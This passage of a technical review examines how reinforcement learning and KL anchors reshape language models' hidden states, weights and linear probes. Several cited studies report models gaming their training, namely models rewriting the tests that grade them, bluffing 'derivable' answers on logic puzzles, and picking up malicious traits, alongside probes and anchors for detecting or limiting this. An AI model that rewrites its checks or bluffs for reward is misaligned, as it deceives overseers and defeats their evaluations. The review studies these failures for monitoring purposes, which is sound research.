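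The rotation analysis gave more mixed results. Its score is 1 when coordinates match one to one, and a completely random rotation in this model's 1,536 dimensions would score about 0.10. On the competition solutions, the SFT pair scored 0.11 and the ProRL pair 0.16. Chan and colleagues describe the ProRL mapping as nearly one to one, which is inconsistent with a score of 0.16. On MMLU-Pro questions, the ProRL pair scored 0.83.

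Six other RLVR pairs scored between 0.44 and 0.99 on the competition solutions and at least 0.96 on MMLU-Pro. The coordinates therefore moved most on text that resembled the training task, and most of all in the longest run. Embedding training raised the ProRL pair's score from 0.16 to 0.86, so the shift was largely reversible there. But it lowered a Qwen3-4B pair's score from 0.81 to 0.59, so it does not always bring two models closer together.

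It is still unclear why RLVR would rearrange neighbours while preserving the overall shape. Chan and colleagues suggest that RLVR groups related reasoning steps, but they did not test this.

### Stable directions, used differently

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning after *mid-training*, an extra stage of training on selected mathematics, code and science text. In three models and on three kinds of input, the CKA between the mid-trained model and the same model after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998 at every layer. They computed CKA from hidden states averaged over the tokens of each of 200 inputs, which can hide changes at individual tokens.

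Behaviour can change a lot even when CKA is this high. During reinforcement learning, models whose mid-training included science text gained 17 to 28 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert science questions. If the geometry barely changes during a gain of that size, it might also barely change during a similar loss.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked the concepts of taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. For each concept, they wrote pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in that concept, then computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of one group from that of the other. They then used GRPO to train two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. In some runs, the models could rewrite the tests that graded them. The concept directions recomputed after training had a cosine similarity of at least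 0.99 with the originals.

In the runs where the models learned to rewrite the tests, however, their hidden states moved steadily further along one of those directions, the shortcut direction. Position along it separated cheating answers from the rest with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions such as formality. (The AUC is the chance that a random cheating answer scores higher than a random other answer, so guessing gives 0.5.) A direction can therefore keep its meaning while reinforcement learning changes how often and how strongly the model activates it.

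A much smaller model gave the opposite result on stability. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint trained by GRPO on grade-school mathematics. The direction separating reasoning questions from factual ones had an average cosine of 0.45 between the two models, with a low of 0.17 in the middle layers. The cosine between the two models' activations fell from 0.99 at the first layer to 0.49 at the last. A refit probe still separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 1.00.

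That perfect score is weak evidence that anything subtle survived, because a classifier given only the words of each question reached 0.99. Nabi did not test a frozen probe or train the checkpoint. If the checkpoint started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, some of the measured change would come from that earlier tuning rather than GRPO. The result is a reason to measure stability in each new model, but it can't show how much GRPO typically moves a direction.

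### Tracking features through training

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few features in a large dictionary. They trained one dictionary on hidden states from the original model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing across all of them. In the main run, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps. The dictionary for this run had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time.

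Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change in any feature's average activation was nearly five times as large near the output as in the early layers. About 86% of the total increase in feature activity came in the first 50 steps. The features that became more active responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Those that became less active responded to the people, objects and units in a problem, and to connecting phrases.

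Du and colleagues tested whether these features mattered by adding the amplified ones to the original model's hidden state, without training the model. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Original, with features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

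This short run mostly taught the network how to present an answer. A run that continued for 2,000 more steps also made its answers more accurate, raising the share correct in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

The dictionary leaves slightly more than half of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, so the method could miss changes in that part. The average change was small, but many minor features still became active or inactive. The overlap between the sets of active features before and after training fell to 0.72, which means that about one feature in six was replaced if the sets were equal in size.

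### Checkpoints that hardly moved

A model that reinforcement learning barely changed gives only weak evidence about whether a frozen probe survives such training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested a frozen probe for harmful requests on four checkpoints from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained by reinforcement learning. The checkpoints' activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the original models, and the probe's AUC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos therefore dropped the checkpoints from the main study.

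The two smallest of the four RLVR pairs in Chan and colleagues' embedding comparison come from the same collection as the larger models Tsatsos tested. These smaller models may have changed more than the larger ones, but their high rotation scores (0.95 and 0.99) suggest that they hardly changed either. The ProRL and Qwen3-4B pairs are better evidence that a backbone stays useful after a real change.

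The main study used distilled and instruction-tuned models, which had changed much more. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If that were the only change and the two classes formed equal spherical clusters, the fraction of the separation a frozen probe kept would be the cosine of the angle, or 87% at 30 degrees. This predicts 82% to 86% for the distilled models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the turn may have been in directions that have no weight in the probes. Across both kinds of model, AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test.

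AUC measures only ranking, though, and a deployed classifier also has a threshold. With their original thresholds, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the original models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A frozen head can keep its AUC and still raise many more false alarms. Recalibrating the threshold would address this without retraining the head.

### Which weights move

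Reinforcement learning also changes fewer weights than SFT does. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints in *The Path Not Taken* and found that 36% to 92% of the stored weights were unchanged after RLVR, versus 0.6% to 19% after SFT. Runwal and colleagues report that reinforcement learning changed about 5% of weights, while mid-training changed more than 90%.

Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. The checkpoints use a 16-bit number format, which rounds away updates smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, so many "unchanged" weights had probably received updates too small to store.

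Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR changed *principal weights* less often than chance would predict and favoured weights of small magnitude. Principal weights are those that contribute most to the directions in which a weight matrix amplifies its input most strongly. RLVR barely changed the strength of these top directions and turned them only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. Five RLVR runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, also tended to change the same weights, with an overlap of about 0.58 in one layer where chance would give about 0.43.

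Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the small change each step makes to the policy, which steers updates away from weights that strongly affect the output. As evidence, they rewrote two layers in rotated coordinates without changing the model's function. Agreement between runs fell to chance in those layers but stayed high in the others. They used principal weights as a proxy for the weights' effect on the output, because measuring that effect directly takes too much computation for long reasoning.

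Update directions can be less steady when a model learns to exploit its reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a similarity of about 0.8 between the main update directions at steps 20 and 80 in runs without reward hacking. In runs with reward hacking, the similarity was about 0.2 lower, and in a few parts of the network it fell below 0.1.

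Robot policies show a different pattern. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines policies whose action expert, as in π₀, builds each arm movement from noise in a few steps. Small *timestep modules* indicate which step the network is on. Reinforcement learning changed 70% to 95% of the weights in these modules and under 5% of those in the attention and feed-forward layers. The changes to the modules were also *low-rank*, with 6 to 30 directions accounting for 95% of each update, compared with 250 to 650 when the policy learned from demonstrations.

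Reinforcement learning trains the policy only at the few steps used to generate movements. Learning from demonstrations at those same steps also produced low-rank updates, so reinforcement learning itself is not the cause of the low rank. The changes to the attention and feed-forward layers were sparse but not low-rank.

Oh and colleagues then kept only some of the trained weights and restored the others to their original values. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, average success was 60.8% before reinforcement learning and 86.3% after. Keeping only the trained timestep modules gave 80.9%, and keeping only the other trained weights gave 66.6%. The GR00T N1.5 model was an exception and lost most of its gain in both cases. The timestep modules belong to the action expert, so changing them can't affect an output computed only from the vision-language backbone.

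### How a skill can collapse when the geometry looks stable

Some of the visual models described earlier lost more than half their score on a single benchmark. The hidden-state studies above used text-only models and do not report a comparable drop, so the results may differ because the models are different. But both results could also hold for one model, for several reasons.

CKA can stay close to 1 even when a whole feature is lost. Suppose the hidden states vary mainly along one direction, with a variance of 1, and a second, unrelated direction encodes the number of objects in a picture, with a variance of 0.06. If training sets the second direction to zero for every picture, no refit probe can recover the count from these two directions, but the CKA between the hidden states before and after training is still 0.998.

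A skill can also depend on very few features. Du and colleagues identified a small set of features that were active during arithmetic and removed them from a trained model. Accuracy fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on grade-school problems and from 20.8% to 11.7% on harder ones, but by only about 2 points on general knowledge. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. This shows that a narrow internal change can cause a narrow loss, but not that reinforcement learning makes such changes by itself.

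Small changes can also add up over a long answer. If training gave each token an extra 0.2% chance of an unrecoverable error, 63% of 500-token answers would fail, but a measure averaged over tokens would barely change.

The amount of change a comparison finds also depends on the inputs. The ProRL model's coordinates looked almost untouched on general questions but thoroughly mixed on competition mathematics. A comparison on ordinary text could miss a change that affects only crowded pictures or scanned documents. Like a KL penalty measured on the current task, Zhu and colleagues' finding about weights does not guarantee that other skills are safe.

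Finally, the model may retain the information but stop using it. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction shows how much a model's use of a direction can change even when the direction itself is stable. Kumar and colleagues' visual model, which miscounted, might still have represented the correct count somewhere in its hidden state.

Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by fitting probes to the lost skill, on that skill's own inputs, before and after training. For the counting model, if a probe fitted before training still predicted the correct count afterward, that would suggest a change in how the model uses the count. If only a probe refitted after training worked, the network would still encode the count, but in different coordinates. If both failed, the network would have lost the count, or at least stopped encoding it in a form that a linear head can decode.

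## Whether an anchor prevents internal change or only hides it

An anchor makes the hidden state harder to judge from outside, because it trains the output that a developer would otherwise watch for signs of damage. A steady output could mean that the hidden state has hardly moved, or that it has moved in ways that don't affect that output. Similarly, a draft head's acceptance length looked excellent while its policy was failing.

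Let $h_0(x)$ be the hidden state for input $x$ before reinforcement learning and $h(x)$ the state afterwards. An anchor keeps a head's output close to its earlier value on the anchor inputs. The question is whether $h(x)$ then also stays close to $h_0(x)$, on those inputs and on others. A weaker form of stability would still be useful. If $h(x) = A\,h_0(x)$ with the same invertible matrix $A$ for every $x$, the state has kept all its information in new coordinates, and a refitted linear head could still use that information.

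### Changes that one head cannot register

Suppose a classifier computes its score $w \cdot h$ from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. For a given input, holding the score fixed stops the hidden state from moving along $w$, but it can still move in the 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to $w$. This is why the probe in the two-head example could change while the anchored output stayed at 1. A step in a random direction has, on average, only 1/4,096 of its squared length along $w$, so most changes barely affect any one head.

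If the head trains too, the anchor doesn't protect even the direction $w$. Suppose training rotates every hidden state $h$ by a matrix $Q$. If the head's weights also rotate by $Q$, the score is $(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w \cdot h$, the same as before. An anchor on a trainable head therefore can't rule out a rotation, however large.

### What varied inputs and a whole vocabulary add

This argument treats each input separately, but the network uses the same weights for all of them, so a weight change that has no effect on one input may affect another. Suppose the last layer multiplies an earlier layer's output $z$ by a matrix $W$, so that $h = Wz$. An anchor on a frozen head requires $w^\top \Delta W z = 0$ for every anchor input, where $\Delta W$ is the change in $W$. If the inputs are varied enough for $z$ to span its whole space, this gives $w^\top \Delta W = 0$. This condition is much stronger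 than the one from a single input, but it still leaves 4,095 of every 4,096 independent changes to $W$ free.

The text head can close this gap because it has a separate vector for every token in the vocabulary. If the text head is frozen and the differences between those vectors span all 4,096 dimensions, then keeping the token probabilities identical on the same varied inputs forces $\Delta W$ to be zero.

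Reinforcement learning usually trains the text head as well. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out what identical outputs imply in that case. Let $g(y)$ be the text head's vector for token $y$, and pick any token $y_0$ for comparison. The probabilities then satisfy

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = h(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big).$$

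If the models before and after training give the same probabilities, these products are equal in both. Take as many tokens as the state has dimensions, and make their difference vectors the columns of a matrix, $L_0$ before training and $L$ after. Then $L^\top h(x) = L_0^\top h_0(x)$, so

$$h(x) = A\,h_0(x), \qquad A = L^{-\top}L_0^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ is the same for every input. The argument requires the difference vectors to span the whole space. This condition is easy to meet in a language model, which has far more tokens than hidden dimensions.

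Exact agreement on the text therefore guarantees the weaker form of stability. But the theorem covers only the final hidden state, so it doesn't guarantee this stability for a head that uses a middle layer. Two networks can reach the same final state through different earlier layers.

### Why a small KL guarantees much less

In practice an anchor leaves a small divergence in the outputs. Nielsen and colleagues prove that, however small the KL divergence between two models, the hidden states of one can be far from any linear transformation of the other's. In their construction, both models give nearly all the probability to the same token on each input, so their outputs almost agree. But the token vectors are arranged in a different order in each model, so the hidden states must be too.

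The KL divergence can stay small while the hidden state changes, because it gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose the original model is nearly certain of the next token and gives two others probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion. If training swaps those two probabilities, the KL divergence is only 0.000007 nats, but each token's score has moved by 6.9. If the text head is frozen, the hidden state must change to produce the new scores.

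Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use those scores, or *logits*, to get a better guarantee. Their *logit distance* is the root of the average squared difference between the two models' score vectors, after centering each vector on zero. They prove that a small logit distance does imply similar hidden states, up to a linear map. They also connect it to the KL divergence. If neither model gives any token a probability below $\tau$, then

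$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The factor $1/\tau$ makes this bound useless for a language model. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a minimum probability of one in ten billion, and a divergence of 0.007 nats (the limit that He and colleagues' policies stayed within), the bound allows a logit distance of about 385,000. Any two models with that vocabulary and minimum probability are at most about 8,900 apart, so the bound excludes nothing.

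Nielsen and colleagues also compared the two measures as training losses in supervised experiments where a student network copied a teacher. On images labelled with visual attributes, a student that minimized the KL divergence lost the linear separation between attributes, while one that minimized a form of the logit distance kept it. A developer could use the logit distance as an anchor during reinforcement learning, though it would also restrict changes to the logits of tokens that the model almost never writes.

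These theorems describe the worst case. A student usually starts from different weights than its teacher, whereas an anchored policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model and moves away in small steps. Experiments are needed to determine whether it drifts into the bad cases.

### Output anchors that limit internal change

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured behaviour and hidden states while varying an anchor's strength. They trained language models on mathematics and programming, then tested 15 aspects of behaviour that the training did not target, including refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, following instructions, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the evidence).

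Two models of 3 billion parameters were given supervised training with a KL penalty at several strengths. The table covers 112 behavioural measurements across the two models and two subjects. A measurement counts as unchanged only if a statistical test places it within 5 points of its original value. Measurements that appear in neither of the last two columns were too noisy to classify.

| KL weight | Average change, in points | Changed | Unchanged |
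|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change. It applied to good and bad changes alike, so it also removed some improvements.

Elcock and colleagues measured internal change using seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each concept, they collected two contrasting groups of examples, averaged the hidden states of each group, and measured the distance between the averages. Ordinary SFT brought the groups closer together for several concepts, and the KL penalty moved them back toward their original distance. In the Qwen model trained on mathematics, the refusal groups were 0.87 times as far apart as before training at a KL weight of 0.05, and 0.92 times at higher weights, which removed about two-fifths of the compression that remained at 0.05.

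Training applied the penalty only to mathematics and programming text, but the penalty also limited changes in hidden states on examples about refusal. This is the best evidence that an output anchor can limit internal change, even on inputs it wasn't applied to. The evidence comes from supervised training, with one run per setting. A stronger penalty can also slow learning of the new task, which would itself reduce internal change.

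The measure also doesn't capture the direction from one average to the other, only the distance between them. That direction could have rotated a lot even with a ratio of 0.92, so a frozen refusal probe might still fail.

Changes in these distances correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations ranging from 0.57 for a preference for coordinating with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. These figures pool models trained by different methods, so part of the correlation may reflect that SFT changed both behaviour and hidden states more than reinforcement learning did.

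Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used a measure that does detect rotation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on new facts with supervised fine-tuning and tested its accuracy on old ones. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the old facts by about 15 points from its peak. With a KL term that kept the model close to a snapshot from early in training, accuracy fell by about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning.

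For the internal measurement, they taught the model that 10,000 invented places were in real countries. Some runs used names like "Bergadena", built from pieces of real place names, and others used random identifiers. As training went on, they compared layer-14 hidden states for known entities that were not in the training data with the states before training. They reported one minus the cosine:

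- With the name-like places and ordinary SFT, the drift rose to about 5% in the first pass through the data and then to about 11%.
- With the name-like places and the KL term, it stayed near 5%.
- With random identifiers and ordinary SFT, it also stayed near 5%.

For a single state, these figures correspond to angles of about 18 and 27 degrees. The KL term removed most of the later drift in a middle layer, where the identical-output theorem gives no guarantee. It left the first 5% in place, as expected, because the snapshot already contained the changes from early training.

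A penalty on the squared distance between old and new weights did not work as well. At a comparable strength, the model still lost about 10 points on old facts, and a stronger penalty interfered with learning new ones. Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of memory. In that model, learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between the hidden states for the two places, which is a special case of the inner-product rule. The disturbance appears in the answer scores, which a KL term restricts directly, while a weight penalty penalizes harmful and harmless weight changes alike.

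The overlap also predicted how much the model forgot. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, and the model lost 2.1 points of old knowledge when trained on them. The most name-like places had a similarity of 0.71, and the model lost 10.3 points when trained on those.

### Internal change behind similar outputs

Elcock and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in some supervised runs without a KL term. Sycophancy and a few other behaviours got worse early in training and then partly recovered, but the hidden states kept moving further from the original states from one checkpoint to the next. Anyone who tested only those behaviours would have concluded that the model was returning to normal.

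Some of that growing distance may have been harmless, since a model has to change somewhere to learn mathematics. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, describe a case where the hidden difference mattered. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each training question used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, but the test questions mixed the two groups. The models' test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

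The next experiments tried to transfer a good model's ability to poor ones. One method trained a poor model to match the good model's next-token probabilities. Another trained the poor model to make its hidden states at the fifth of six layers more like the good model's.

| | Poor model 1 | Poor model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the good model before matching outputs | 0.060 | 0.095 |
| KL after matching outputs | 0.026 | 0.021 |
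| Test accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Test accuracy, matched outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Test accuracy, matched hidden states | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Matching the outputs brought the models' predictions closer together but did not improve test accuracy. Making the output loss five times stronger raised accuracy only to 0.11 and 0.10.

Hidden differences can easily survive in this small network. It has 73 tokens and a hidden state of 128 numbers, so the token probabilities fix at most 72 directions in the hidden state and leave at least 56 free. Large language models don't have this shortage of tokens, but Yang and Park found a similar result with Pythia, a family of language models with a normal vocabulary. After output matching, the student and teacher agreed on 92% to 96% of next tokens, yet the student did little better than with ordinary fine-tuning on questions that required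 combining two facts it had learned separately. In the 160-million-parameter model, matching a late layer's hidden states raised accuracy on these questions from 0.22 to 0.40.

All of this training was supervised, and each pair of models came from different random seeds. The experiments show that similar outputs are weak evidence of similar hidden states, but not that an anchored model would drift as far from its starting point as two separately trained models are from each other.

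### The missing comparison in reinforcement learning

In Elcock and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, GRPO changed the 15 behaviours by an average of 1.5 points across four models, compared with 5.0 for SFT, and largely preserved the distances between concept groups. But all the GRPO runs used the same KL weight, 0.005, so we can't tell from them what the KL term contributed. They also used lower learning rates and fewer steps than the SFT runs.

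Other work varies the KL penalty but does not measure hidden states. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), for example, compares GRPO with and without the penalty and finds no noticeable difference in success rates during training. The two trained models could still differ greatly in their hidden states or not at all.

A search of recent papers found no reinforcement-learning study that compares hidden states in matched runs with and without an anchor. Older research on the features that reinforcement learning produces may contain one. Such a comparison would need to match the runs by reward as well as by training steps, because an anchor that merely slows learning would also reduce internal change. It should also cover several layers, inputs outside the anchor set, and both frozen and refitted heads.

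### When an output fails but the information survives

An output can also change drastically while the hidden state keeps the information behind it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) found this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on logic puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In each puzzle, the model had to decide whether a goal followed from some given facts and rules. It could answer "derivable" with a proof or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow.

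The reward was designed to leave room for bluffing. The model received a fixed reward for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof, but received a reward for "underivable" only if a program accepted its list. Suppose the reward is 1 for a bluff and 1.2 for a valid list, and the model writes a valid list 77% of the time. An honest attempt on an underivable puzzle then receives 0.92 on average, less than a bluff. In many runs with rewards like these, the model stopped giving the honest answer on at least 80% of underivable puzzles.

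Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. They applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing:

- The probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99.
- With its original threshold, it labelled 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable.

The hidden states for underivable puzzles had moved along the probe's direction and crossed the old threshold, but they were still separate from those for derivable puzzles. For example, if the score for underivable puzzles had risen from −2 to 1 during training and the score for derivable puzzles from 3 to 4, a threshold of 0 would now put both kinds in the same class, but a threshold of 2.5 would still separate them.

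Because the probe was frozen, this is stronger evidence than a refit probe would give. As Nabi notes, nothing in GRPO guarantees that a direction found before training stays fixed. But being able to read the answer with a probe does not prove that the model uses it when it writes, and results from one model on one kind of puzzle can't establish how often information survives when the output fails.

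Some runs fell toward bluffing and later became honest again. In the runs that ended honest, including these, the frozen probe classified 91% to 99.6% of puzzles correctly with its original threshold. In the runs that recovered, the internal positions therefore returned to the right side of the threshold along with the answers. In Elcock and colleagues' supervised runs, behaviour also recovered, but the overall distance kept growing. The two measures differ, though, because the distance covers every direction rather than only the one the probe measures.

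*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) warns that a frozen classifier can lose its calibration. It recommends checking calibration on held-out problems throughout training, or freezing the layers that produce the state the classifier uses. It describes the problem as unsolved.

### Anchors on the hidden state itself

If output anchors leave internal change possible, the direct alternative is to penalize the distance between old and new hidden states:

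$$\|h(x) - h_0(x)\|^2.$$

A hidden-state anchor constrains every direction at once, which can also keep the backbone from learning. If training held the final state exactly fixed on the rewarded prompts, the text could change only through the text head. For the backbone to learn from the reward, the anchor has to be loose, act on an earlier layer, or apply to inputs other than those prompts.

Yang and Park tested such an anchor in supervised fine-tuning of their city models. They pulled the fifth layer toward its state before fine-tuning and did not directly constrain the sixth layer or the text head. At its best strength, the anchor cut one model's error on the original distance task from 435 to 183 without any replay. It made no difference to forgetting in the other three models they tested.

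The penalty could also prevent learning. With ordinary fine-tuning, half of the 278 models reached at least 0.89 accuracy on new questions of the kind they had trained on. With a hidden-state anchor, accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. Yang and Park see this as useful because the anchored models learned the task only if their hidden states already supported it, but it would be a drawback for a developer who needs the new skill.

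The full comparison used a gentler version of the anchor, which periodically reset the target to the model's current state. This limits how fast the state can move but not how far it can eventually go. Two good models finished with test accuracies of 0.31 to 0.35 under the gentler version, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 without an anchor and 0.17 to 0.28 with a fixed target. However, the reduction in forgetting came from the fixed target, so the gentler version, which learned best, has not been shown to protect old skills.

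Output anchors also vary in how much they interfere with learning. Kaplan and colleagues' KL term reduced the learning of new facts by less than 1.5 points. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found much greater interference in another supervised setting. They trained models on harmless-looking number sequences from a teacher instructed to behave maliciously, and 29.5% of one Qwen model's answers to ordinary questions became malicious.

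The remedy resembles a hidden-state anchor but works on outputs. It computes one weighted sum of the model's log-probabilities on a fixed set of test answers, chosen to indicate the unwanted trait. Training applies a penalty only when this sum leaves a narrow band around its original value. The share of malicious answers fell to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy on the number task. Reaching the same share with a KL penalty lowered accuracy by about 12 points. However, the remedy did lower accuracy by about 4 points in a Llama model trained to test for hidden animal preferences.

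An anchor this narrow leaves nearly everything else free to change. In one of Liu and colleagues' other experiments, the measured sum fell slightly while the unwanted preference became a little more common. A quantity that training holds steady is also no longer an independent check on the model, so a developer needs a separate probe or test to see what else has changed.

Anchors on a few internal features have the same weakness. BLOCK-EM, a method from Liu and colleagues, restricts selected features of the hidden state to stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned. It worked in short runs, but the unwanted behaviour later returned, apparently through other features.

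Another option is to let the internal coordinates move and update whatever depends on them. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, do this in a reinforcement-learning system that learns a series of grid-world tasks. The system stores a few hundred policies for each task. A separate network turns recordings of their behaviour into coordinates, which the system uses to find a suitable starting point for the next task. When that network trains on new tasks, its mapping drifts and the old coordinates become outdated. An anchor loss on earlier recordings slows the drift, and the system periodically recomputes the coordinates of every stored policy.

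Their anchor protects the separate network and does not act on the policies' hidden states, so it provides no evidence about those states. But the same approach would suit a classifier on a language model's backbone. If the developer keeps labelled examples and refits the classifier after reinforcement learning, the anchor only has to prevent the loss of information that refitting could not recover.
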